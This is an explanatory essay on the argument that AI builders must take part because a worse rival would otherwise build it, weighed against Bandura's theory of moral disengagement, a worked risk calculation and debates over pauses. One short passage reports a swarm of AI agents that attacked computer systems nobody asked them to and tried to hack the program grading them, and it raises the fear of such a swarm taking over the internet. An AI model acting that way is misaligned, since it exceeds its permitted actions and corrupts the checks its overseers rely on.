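# "If we don't build it, someone worse will": justification and moral disengagement among technologists

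## The argument and the theory of moral disengagement

People who build technology they consider dangerous often defend their work by saying that if they stopped, someone less careful would carry on. In the 2020s this has become a standard defence of the companies that develop artificial intelligence, whose leaders say openly that their product could end in catastrophe. Philosophers ask whether the argument is a good one, while psychologists ask how people use such arguments to do harm without feeling guilty. The best-known answer to the psychologists' question is the theory of moral disengagement, developed by Albert Bandura of Stanford University.

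Sam Altman made the argument briefly in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The newsletter Internal Tech Emails reproduces the correspondence from public records in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top fifty or so researchers, hold the technology for the world through a non-profit, and pay its staff roughly as a start-up would. He, Musk and several others founded OpenAI later that year. It is now one of the frontier AI companies, the few that train the most capable models.

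### Two forms of the argument

Altman's email combines two claims. The first, that the technology will be built anyway, leads on its own to the no-difference argument, which holds that a person may do something harmful because someone else would otherwise do it with the same result. The second, his remark about Google, leads to the worse-rival argument, which holds that a person *should* do it because whoever would otherwise do it would cause more harm.

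Both arguments compare the harm to expect if the builder takes part with the counterfactual, the harm to expect if the builder stays out. In the no-difference argument the two harms are equal, and in the worse-rival argument taking part leads to less harm. Nobody can hold both views about the same harm, though people move straight from one to the other. The arguments also support different conclusions. If taking part makes no difference, the builder has one less reason to stay out but still needs a reason to take part, such as the salary or the interest of the work. If taking part reduces the harm, that is itself a reason to do it, and perhaps a duty.

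Holden Karnofsky distinguished the no-difference claim from the worse-rival claim unusually well in an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Karnofsky had co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had just joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He imagined that everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous and would like it to move much more slowly stayed away from AI companies. He thought progress would slow a little because some talented people would be gone, but the remaining companies would "snap up all the investment and capital" and much of the talent. This comes close to the no-difference claim about speed. He makes the worse-rival claim about the outcome. He would like things to go slower, all else equal, but thinks the departure of the worried people would be bad on net. He also told Wiblin that he is married to Anthropic's president and is "not exactly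 a neutral party".

### The premises of the worse-rival argument

Spelled out, the worse-rival argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not this builder takes part.
2. The likely builder, if this one stays out, is more dangerous.
3. Taking part changes who builds the technology, or how they build it.
4. Taking part does not add more harm than it removes.
5. The builder has no better option.

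The claim that someone will build it regardless is a forecast, and it can be correct without establishing when that would happen. If a builder's absence would have delayed a dangerous machine by five years, the builder cannot defend the work merely by saying that the machine was coming anyway. Losing those five years is a harm, and it belongs in the sum that the fourth premise describes.

The claim that someone more dangerous would otherwise build the technology is only a comparison, so some objections that seem to refute it do not. Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI and now campaigns about its dangers. In an open letter to researchers at the companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China. He may be right, and one of them may still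 be less bad than the others. If he is right, though, there may be little gain in having the less bad one build it. If two companies would both lose control of the same system, it matters little which was more conscientious.

The argument also requires a way for taking part to lead to a better result. Altman's in 2015 was to get there before Google. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he expressly denies that the plan is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He relies on what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which competition leads AI companies to copy one another's safety practices. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, which others can adopt. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that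 those companies then take much more interest in the practice. On this account, Anthropic's presence changes how everyone builds AI. This is a larger claim than that Anthropic builds more carefully, and observers can check it against what Anthropic's rivals do.

Amodei writes that a company at the front pulls the others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Some people who accept most of his view disagree with him about whether the benefit outweighs that drawback. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with alignment research, with setting precedents on transparency and with delaying its next large training run, but still finds its net effect hard to justify because it has pushed the frontier forward and pressured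 OpenAI and Google to do the same.

People tend to overlook the premise that no better option is open, perhaps because the range of alternatives has no natural limit. The builder has to compare taking part with everything else that the same talent and money could do, such as research at a non-profit, work in government, or a campaign for an agreement to slow down. So8res (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong, presses the last of these in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Company leaders say that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors, which So8res calls their excuse. So8res is not confident about whether building under such conditions is moral, but is sure that anyone who does so takes on a duty to do "everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". The worse-rival argument treats the race as outside the builder's control, but a large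 company's own actions are part of the race.

### An employee, a company, a country

Technologists make the argument on behalf of an individual, a company or a group of countries, and all three versions appear in the opening pages of Amodei's essay. He recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", which an individual has to answer. He says the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist". He says of the United States and its allies that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had made this last version of the argument more briefly, saying that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

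A premise can be true for one of these parties and false for another. Suppose that China would build dangerous AI if the United States stopped. That would give the American government a reason not to stop, but it would not give Anthropic a reason to exist, because OpenAI and Google would keep building AI in the United States without it. To justify itself, Anthropic also needs a dangerous American rival. Bengio observes that each American company believes it must arrive before the others because it alone would deploy the technology morally, though at most one of them can be right.

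The argument can hold for a company but not for its employees, or the other way round. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees. If so, an engineer who left would likely be replaced by someone about as careful, so the premise about a more dangerous replacement largely fails for the engineer, even if it holds for the company. The world might be better off without a careless company, but a worried engineer inside it might still do more good than their replacement would.

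Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, reasons this way. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he compares the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the industry without it. He is "less sure than I'd like to be" that this is right, but he does not treat the question as decisive for his own choice, provided that his working there would itself do good. He knows safety researchers at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to be there.

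The forecast also changes with the number of people it covers. Any one engineer can resign with hardly any effect on whether a company finishes its next model, but they cannot all do so. Karnofsky asks about the whole group of worried people at once, which is the harder test. His answer, given in July 2025, depends on a belief that most of the other players do not want to slow down. In October 2026 Bengio reported that Altman and Amodei had both called for a slower pace at the UN Security Council, in terms very like his own. Speeches are weak evidence of what rivals want, but what they want can change, and people who rely on a premise about it have to keep checking.

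### How people switch off self-reproach

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) examines how people with ordinary moral standards manage to act against them and still feel all right. He starts with how those standards normally work. Small children behave because others make them. As they grow up, they adopt standards of their own. They watch what they do, judge it against those standards and the circumstances, and reward or punish themselves with self-respect or self-reproach. Bandura calls these inner rewards and punishments self-sanctions. People who expect to feel contempt for themselves after doing something tend not to do it.

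Self-sanctions, however, operate only when something activates them, and people have many ways of keeping them inactive for a particular act. This is moral disengagement, and it leaves people's moral standards unchanged. The University of Texas glossary entry, Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, includes this in its definition: we persuade ourselves that an act is permissible "without changing our moral standards". Bandura points to research showing that adolescents who break the law more do not necessarily hold different values in the abstract, where almost everyone is virtuous, but differ in how easily they disengage.

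Bandura identifies eight mechanisms of moral disengagement and sorts them into four groups by what the person reinterprets: the conduct, their responsibility for it, its effects, or its victims.

| Group | Mechanism | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Moral justification | Presents the harm as service to a worthy cause |
| Conduct | Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a clean name, as when bombing becomes "servicing the target" |
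| Conduct | Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse: my product kills, but cigarettes kill more |
| Responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as dictated by someone or something else |
| Responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Feels little responsibility because many people share in the act |
| Effects | Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoids, plays down or disputes the damage, as tobacco companies did over nicotine |
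| Victims | Dehumanisation | Regards the people harmed as less than human |
| Victims | Attribution of blame | Holds the victims, or the circumstances, at fault |

The two forms of the technologists' argument fall into different groups in Bandura's theory. Someone who says that his participation makes no difference is minimizing his own part in the harm, which belongs to the responsibility group. The claim that a rival would do worse belongs to the conduct group, because it redescribes building the dangerous thing as a way of protecting people from it. Bandura considers the conduct group the most powerful because a high purpose both removes self-reproach and lets people take pride in what they would once have condemned.

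### Comparison, displacement and diffusion

In advantageous comparison, people contrast their own act with something worse, and the worse that thing is, the better their act looks. Bandura's example is the way defenders of the American war in Vietnam played down the destruction by describing the intervention as a rescue from Communist enslavement. He adds that such comparisons rely on utilitarian reasoning, which is easy once people judge that peaceful options would not work and that their own harmful acts will prevent more suffering than they cause, given what the adversary is doing or might do.

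These are almost word for word the premises of the worse-rival argument, which holds that there is no better option, that the rival is more dangerous, and that building the technology does less harm on balance. Bandura calls the calculation "slippery" because the future is uncertain, estimates of a threat are subjective, and people justify harsh measures against small threats by predicting that the threats will grow. He does not say that such judgements are always false. He also writes that "preference for violent options often biases judgment of gravity", so someone who already wants to act tends to see a larger danger. The choice of historical parallel can also affect the judgement. In an experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people were asked how the United States should respond to a totalitarian threat against a small country. They favoured intervention more when the description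 recalled Munich in 1938 than when it recalled Vietnam.

One of Bandura's cases shows how the technologists' argument differs from cruder comparisons. Terpil, an American arms dealer who had once worked for the CIA, supplied torture equipment to Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda. When an interviewer asked whether he had any qualms, he answered that the people at Dow Chemical could not have thought about the consequences of selling napalm either, and that he doubted they felt any more responsible than he did. But Dow was not going to equip Amin's torture chambers if Terpil declined, so its conduct had no bearing on what he ought to have done. In a worse-rival argument, the rival is supposed to be the one who will do the work if the technologist declines. If that is true, the comparison is relevant, and any sensible person would make it. The argument is therefore harder to dismiss than Terpil's,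 but also a more convincing excuse.

In the classic studies of displacement of responsibility, people shift responsibility upwards to a superior. Stanley Milgram ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks, and told them that he took full responsibility for the consequences. The closer and more legitimate the authority, the more of them obeyed to the end. Bandura distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, duty to one's superiors and accountability for the effects of one's actions. The ideal functionary has a strong sense of duty and works hard and well, but feels no accountability for the results.

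Although no one gives a chief executive orders, as the experimenter did in Milgram's studies, he can say that the market, a competitor or China forced him to act. Bandura classifies the claim that circumstances forced one's hand as attribution of blame, but it shifts responsibility just as an order from above does. Ethics Unwrapped's example of displacement of responsibility is a company that says silly environmental regulations forced it to hide its violations. Bengio suspects something similar of the chief executives of AI companies. He writes that they say in public that there is a choice to make, but don't act as if they believe they have one.

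Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people share responsibility for an act so widely that none of them feels it. Bandura writes that this happens through division of labour, group decisions, and collective action. In an experiment he published with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson in 1975, volunteers supervised a group of problem-solvers and could punish poor performance with what they believed were electric shocks, at any strength they chose. They chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the level as a team than when each was individually responsible. A demeaning description of the problem-solvers also raised the level, and the two conditions together raised it most.

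Division of labour can lead to moral disengagement without any ill will. Each job seems harmless, and people focus on doing their own part well instead of on the morality of the whole enterprise. Bandura quotes a prison guard whose job in 126 gas executions was to strap the condemned man's legs to the chair. "I never pulled the trigger," the guard said. "I wasn't the executioner." Terpil's trade depended on manufacturers, warehouse operators, licensing agents and shippers, most of them respectable, who each handled a small part of it.

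A large AI company divides its work just as finely, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described to *Time* a mood that fits the theory. In the passage Bengio quotes, Coxon speaks of "almost resignation" among the staff: they accept that the race is happening and conclude that the best they can do is to put their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Their attitude may reflect displacement and diffusion of responsibility, but it may also reflect an honest belief in the argument's five premises, held by people who have thought about it and cannot find anything better to do.

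### A reason or an excuse

Bandura accepts that some justifications for doing harm are good. He notes that thinkers devised the rules of just war to specify when people may rightly use violence. But he complains that people are so good at justifying violence that they present every kind of cruelty as justified. It is disputed whether his theory offers any way to tell good justifications from bad ones.

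Zarkesh's letter shows how close justification and moral disengagement can be. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere when they judged that the world would be safer with cautious people among those building AI, and does not think the judgement was foolish. But for everyone who came to depend on that judgement, a kinder view of OpenAI made their own speed harder to justify, so that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Zarkesh saw the full extent of this "motivated reasoning", or reasoning steered by a wish, only after leaving.

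When a technologist says that someone worse would build it, one question is whether the five premises are true, which depends on rivals, timing and alternatives. Another is whether the speaker believes them because of the evidence or because they let him go on working with an easy mind. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because how comfortable a belief is doesn't determine whether it is true. A listener can't tell from the statement alone whether the premises are true or why the speaker believes them.

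## The case that taking part can reduce the harm

The worse-rival argument is sound only if a careful builder leaves the world safer than it would be without one. Its defenders describe three ways this could happen. The careful builder could be in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and use its head start to slow down and make its system safe. It could adopt safety practices that its rivals then copy. Or it could tell governments and the public what it learns at the frontier, so that they regulate AI sooner or better. A company can attempt all three, but they depend on different facts, so it may fail at one and succeed at another.

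### Leading at the decisive moment

In his email of May 2015, Altman proposed building general AI first and having a non-profit hold the technology for the world. A month later he gave Musk more detail in a message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The new organisation would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman thought the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it when the answer wasn't obvious. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups but have no financial stake in what they built, which Altman hoped would remove some of the conflict of interest. In November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

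Musk described the alternative in February 2016, when he wrote that if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Altman's claim that a better-designed organisation would handle the technology better is reasonable, but founders can change the design. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned Musk that giving AI away openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, one of the co-founders, answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. Sutskever had a safety reason for this, and it may have been a good one, but the founders were already narrowing what openness meant when OpenAI was less than a month old. Anyone who relies on a builder to be careful has to predict how it will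 behave years later, under pressures it has not yet faced.

Zarkesh describes a larger drift at Anthropic. At first the company was unsure whether to do research that makes models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker gives a more general reason to want careful companies in the lead. He argues that a company can reduce the risk by monitoring its models more closely during training, or by waiting when something looks dangerous. Both are expensive, and he expects companies to do them mainly out of conviction, which they can act on only if they are ahead and have some market power. If the leaders paused today, he argues, the followers would catch up, and everyone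 would then adopt riskier strategies. Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so a pause now would use up the lead before it was needed. Mechanize, a company that was advertising for engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

If a lead is valuable because it gives a company time to be careful, its length matters a great deal. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spare when it matters. In his September essay, Amodei suggested that the risk could be greatly reduced if developers had an extra year or two to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend) before models reach critical capabilities. A month is at most a twelfth of that time, though it might be worth more than that if AI systems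 are doing much of the safety research by then, as the companies hope.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls those hopes nebulous. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try hard to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. He therefore accepts the worse-rival argument for a country, but only as a last resort after a serious attempt to end the race by agreement.

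### Setting an example

Amodei puts less weight on winning. He argues in his November essay that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He concludes that how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it, and that with the right choices the risks can become very small.

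The race to the top is meant to spread those choices through published techniques and competition for recruits. Sometimes customers or the press also push rivals to match a responsible practice. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate them because they are implicit and nobody directs them. He accepts that commercial competition also produces a race to the bottom, but regards the race to the top as a powerful way to counteract it.

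Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI first, and a company can lead by example without finishing first. In a footnote, he says the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. A careful company could therefore stay a little behind, keep part of its influence and add less to the speed of the race. Anyone defending a company at the very front has to show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed.

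His denial also applies only to the contest among companies. When Amodei writes about countries, he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so the order of finishing does matter there. CA23 thinks it matters to Anthropic among companies too. Based on the company's behaviour, CA23 describes its strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to spend its lead on alignment research. Amodei would presumably reply, as he says in the essay, that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can make real sacrifices and still try to stay ahead.

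Amodei's evidence that rivals copy good practices is mostly an anecdote about recruitment, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. Critics' partial agreement is more telling. CA23, who considers the strategy deeply flawed, writes that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

### Informing governments

Altman already had this third route in mind in 2015, when he told Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". He had been planning a public letter about regulation, but suggested waiting until the organisation existed so that he could publish it with a message beginning "now that we are doing this". Building the technology makes a person's warnings harder to dismiss as ignorance but easier to dismiss as self-interest. Amodei reports that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism"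 and regulatory capture, meaning that the company wants rules that suit itself.

Builders also learn things that governments need to know. Amodei thinks that proposals to slow down in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". One of his main reasons for wanting a slower pace is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

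This is important information, but it came from OpenAI's systems, and the world would have had it without Anthropic. Governments might likewise have learned anything else a careful company reveals from a rival, an independent evaluator or someone who resigned. Anthropic's best answer is probably the access it offers outsiders. It has published risk reports, and in September it committed to giving outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, before any law required it to. Commercial success also brings influence over policy, which CA23 lists among the arguments for Anthropic's strategy.

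But influence can also do harm. Zarkesh gives Anthropic credit for working with politicians and raising awareness of the risks, but believes that its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of China and of its competitors have held back cooperation. If so, the company's prominence in Washington has made cooperation, one of the alternatives to racing, less likely.

### "Against SURA" and Plan C

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, a defence of keeping careful companies in the AI race. SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that stopping and raising the alarm is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). It applies to people, companies and countries that are "alignment-pilled", Alexander's term for those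 that take the problem of aligning AI seriously. Under SURA, such companies must stop even if they expect the others to carry on, and their employees must resign even if they work on safety or think their company is better than its competitors. An alignment-pilled United States would have to ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever it expected of China.

Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, to everything else. But he thinks the world probably won't agree to one, and he worries about what happens then. Plan C is for the case where AI companies keep racing. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander believes that Plan C worked in a large share of the futures in which humanity survives, and that people should therefore campaign for Plan A while preparing Plan C as well as they can. Companies and employees who follow SURA give up Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A. If Plan A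 then fails, the race continues without the people who were most worried about it.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sets out Plan C as a sequence:

1. The alignment-pilled companies race, and widen their lead over the others as far as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree on a pause among themselves. (There may be only one such company left by then.)
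3. They devote themselves entirely to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, opposes the plan, which he thinks is in practice the same as openly jingoistic calls to accelerate. But his summary shows that nearly all of the plan's safety comes from the third step, and the length of that step depends on the lead gained in the first. Unlike the race to the top as Amodei describes it, Plan C would work even if no rival copied anything.

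Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, accepts that an agreed pause is best but may well not happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He thinks the choice between the plans is less stark than Alexander supposes, because most actions that help one also help the other to some extent. He expects reasonable versions of "stop and raise the alarm" to improve even Plan C's chances on balance. The disagreement is partly about degree. If every careful person left every AI company, Plan C would be over, but a few prominent resignations might leave it intact and frighten the companies.

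In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a frontier company announce that it has stopped its research into more capable models, on terms it defines for itself, and move the staff to alignment work and products. If the other companies don't follow, it resumes training. Anthropic took a small step of this kind when it postponed its next large training run. Irving's proposal is a middle course between stopping for good and racing, and Alexander's argument has much less force against it because the company can still restart.

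Decker would answer that the followers catch up during the pause. A company with a long lead would lose something important that way. But if CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead would be less than a month, Anthropic would lose little time that could have helped make a superintelligent system safe, and Plan C would be in trouble with or without the pause.

### A worked example

The worse-rival argument compares the chance of catastrophe if a careful builder takes part with the chance if it stays out. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the rival leads (*r*) and 15% if the careful builder leads (*s*). If the careful builder takes part, it has a 30% chance of leading (*q*), but its presence speeds up the race and adds some further risk (*a*). If it stays out, the chance that anyone builds the technology at all is *p*.

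Risk if it takes part = *q·s* + (1 − *q*)*·r* + *a*

Risk if it stays out = *p·r*

In the first case, someone is assumed certain to build the technology, so *p* is 100%. Staying out then leaves a risk of 20%. Taking part leaves a risk of 18.5% (0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 20%) plus *a*, the risk added by the faster race. Taking part therefore lowers the risk only if *a* is below 1.5 percentage points.

Now let *p* be 90%. The risk from staying out falls to 18%, and taking part is worse even if the race gets no faster at all. A one-in-ten chance that nobody would have built the technology is enough to reverse the answer. In general, taking part wins when

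*a* < *q*(*r* − *s*) − (1 − *p*)*r*

The first term on the right is the benefit of sometimes having a better leader. The second is the added risk from making certain a technology that might never have appeared. In the example, the better leader removes five points of risk, three times in ten, while all twenty points disappear if nobody builds the technology. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that "someone will build it anyway". With these figures, a careful builder needs to be at least 92.5% sure of that claim, even before counting the added risk from a faster race.

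Less pessimistic assumptions can rescue the case, and the three ways of lowering risk do so by changing different parts of the sum.

| Assumptions | Risk if it takes part, before adding *a* | Risk if it stays out | Taking part wins if *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures, *p* = 100% | 18.5% | 20% | 1.5 points |
| *p* = 90% | 18.5% | 18% | never wins |
| *p* = 90%, and the careful builder's own risk is only 2% | 14.6% | 18% | 3.4 points |
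| *p* = 90%, and rivals copy its practices, cutting their risk to 18% | 17.1% | 18% | 0.9 points |
| *p* = 90%, and its warnings create a 5% chance that governments stop everyone | 17.6% | 18% | 0.4 points |

Taking part reduces the risk most when the careful builder is far safer than its rival, as Amodei hopes it can be when he speaks of very small risks. Lifland disputes that the risk would be so small, at least without an international agreement. CA23 thinks Anthropic's models obviously misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways, which is some evidence that *s* is lower than *r* today. It's weaker evidence about superintelligent systems, which might fail in ways that current ones cannot. Even a very safe builder also needs a good enough chance of leading. If its own risk were 2% but it had only a 10% chance of leading, taking part would give a risk of 18.2%, and it would again do better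 to stay out.

Copying helps even if the careful builder never leads, so the race to the top is less risky than Plan C. On the other side, Zarkesh complains that Anthropic has sped up the race, which amounts to claiming that *a* is large. Zarkesh blames the company both for putting pressure on American rivals and for accelerating China through distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

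The answer depends on differences of one or two percentage points, and nobody has measured any of these quantities that precisely. Someone who is unsure whether *r* is 10% or 40% cannot claim that the calculation clearly favours building or clearly opposes it. For the calculation to favour building, a builder must be nearly certain that others would go ahead, and must expect either to be much safer than they are or to change how they behave.

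### What the sum leaves out

The most important omission is the benefits of AI. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. On this view, not building the technology also means letting people die of diseases it could have cured.

Counting the benefits can reverse the result in the example. When *p* is 90% and the race gets no faster, taking part raises the risk of catastrophe from 18% to 18.5%, but it also raises the chance that the world gets the technology without a catastrophe from 72% to 81.5%. The second increase is nineteen times the first, so taking part is worthwhile unless the catastrophe is more than nineteen times as bad as the benefits are good. Someone who thinks of a catastrophe as the end of humanity and all its descendants may consider it far worse than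 that, but a person with a serious illness might disagree.

This defence of building differs from the worse-rival argument, though, and each weakens the other. If a rival would certainly build the technology, most of the benefits would arrive anyway, so the careful builder can't claim credit for them. If no one else would build it, the benefits do depend on the careful builder, but there is no worse rival. Amodei covers both possibilities when he warns that staying out either loses the benefits or hands AI to authoritarian powers. His point about authoritarian powers does strengthen the case for building, because the people of a country might see few benefits from an AI that their dictator controls.

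The sum also leaves out delay. Suppose the technology would arrive a few years later without the careful builder, and safety researchers used the time to cut the rival's risk from 20% to 18%. That would change the comparison as much as a one-in-ten chance that the technology never came. If nobody used the time well, the delay would do little for safety and would lose some of those cures.

The sum leaves out other options, such as Irving's conditional pause. It also treats all catastrophes alike and counts only outcomes. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but he still finds it "rather" deontologically evil to build something that might kill everyone.

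### The employee's version

An engineer deciding whether to work at an AI company faces a smaller version of the same comparison. Philosophers and career advisers call this issue replaceability. If one person turns down a job, the employer usually hires someone else, so the impact of taking the job is the difference between what that person would do in it and what their replacement would do.

The philosopher William MacAskill developed the idea in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that people who want to do good may achieve more by taking a highly paid job and giving away much of their salary than by working for a charity. If someone refuses a job at a bank, another graduate will take it and do much the same work, but probably keep the money. The donations would therefore not have happened otherwise, and this can justify taking even some jobs that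 do a certain amount of harm.

One reply comes from labour economics. Employers do not have a fixed number of posts to fill. When an additional capable person is willing to work in an industry, it ends up with somewhat more or better staff, and a refusal has the opposite effect. Anyone who replaces the person who refuses also leaves a gap in another job. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill helped to found, later decided that it had overemphasised replaceability.

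The reply is especially relevant to AI companies because they compete hard for a small number of exceptional researchers. If an engineer's replacement would be nine-tenths as productive, her joining adds only a tenth of her output to the company's work. If the company couldn't find anyone comparable, her joining adds most of her output.

This is a problem for a worried engineer who wants to claim that the harm would happen without her but the good would not. MacAskill's banker can consistently claim this, because the harm comes from the banking and the good from the donations. A safety researcher may be able to as well, if her colleagues would build the model just as fast without her but test it less well. The claim is much harder to defend for an engineer who trains more capable models. She uses the same skill to contribute to the company's lead and to the speed of the race, so if she is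 hard to replace in building the lead, she is also hard to replace in speeding up the race.

Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, all of these people should resign. The replaceability argument suggests treating them differently, and the safety researcher has the best case for staying under it. But it covers only the work they do. Mowshowitz thinks that resigning from a major AI company while raising the alarm obviously works, and a replacement cannot supply the effect of that protest. An employee who stays gives up that effect and has to count the loss against staying.

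### Elections, wars and doomsday devices

Alexander and his critics have also argued by analogy. In a reply to Buterin, Alexander offered four analogies, all about what to do after someone has tried hard for a fair bargain and failed. Ben Pace, a LessWrong writer who finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful, quotes them in full in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). He then proposes four others, changing the facts of each situation so that joining the better side looks absurd.

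Alexander says he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, though he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He would not ask a Democratic candidate to drop out halfway through and let the Republicans win. Pace imagines working for a company devoted to AI safety while a competitor builds a doomsday device. His company decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. The two cases differ in whether taking part adds to the danger. An election fills one office, and someone will hold it whoever withdraws. In terms of the worked example, *p* is 100% and *a* is close to zero. In Pace's story, the company's decision means that two doomsday devices are being built instead of one.

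Alexander also says that he would not tell Ukraine to surrender, its soldiers to desert or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it. Pace replies by imagining a Mexico where drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. The government breaks up the cartels' plot, and Pace asks whether it should now reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too. The two cases differ in whether anyone has power over both sides. Mexico's government can stop both armies, and the militia has no excuse once the cartels have been dealt with, whereas Ukraine has no world government to call on to stop the invasion. The United States government could restrain every American AI company at once, so a company that points to its American rivals is more like the militia. Competition between the United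 States and China is closer to Ukraine's case, because no authority has power over both countries.

Alexander argues that no country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace imagines that firing more than a hundred of them would cause human extinction. One country secretly races to build enough to threaten everyone and seize power, and another races to make the same threat first. The two examples differ in whether possessing the weapons is a defence. A country can deter attack for decades with a nuclear arsenal it never uses. Building a superintelligent AI may be dangerous even if its owner never means to use it against anyone, because the owner could lose control of it. To the extent that the danger is loss of control, a second builder does not protect against the first.

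Alexander's last example is Twitter. He hates it but stays because he thinks bad people would dominate the public square if good and honest people left. Pace invents TwitBook, a social network so addictive that it is killing its users, and FaceSpace, a competitor that kills them too. FaceSpace's founders plan to attract everyone alive and then make the platform safe, or perhaps persuade people to give up social media altogether. The two examples differ in how harmful the better side's own product is. One decent person's posts on Twitter hurt hardly anyone, whereas FaceSpace does the damage it was founded to prevent, and its founders have put off fixing this until after they win. Plan C also leaves most of the safety work until after the race for the lead. The comparison with FaceSpace is unfair to a careful company whose systems are already much safer than its rivals', but it is much closer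 if the company is counting on a last-minute pause to make them safe.

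## The case that the argument is moral disengagement

Calculating the risks can show whether a careful builder ought to take part, but not why a particular builder believes the premises. Critics who see the "someone worse will build it" argument as moral disengagement suspect that builders already want to keep building, and come to believe the claim about rivals because it makes them more comfortable continuing. These critics draw partly on technologists' statements about their own work and partly on Bandura's findings about other harmful industries.

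### A resignation and two replies

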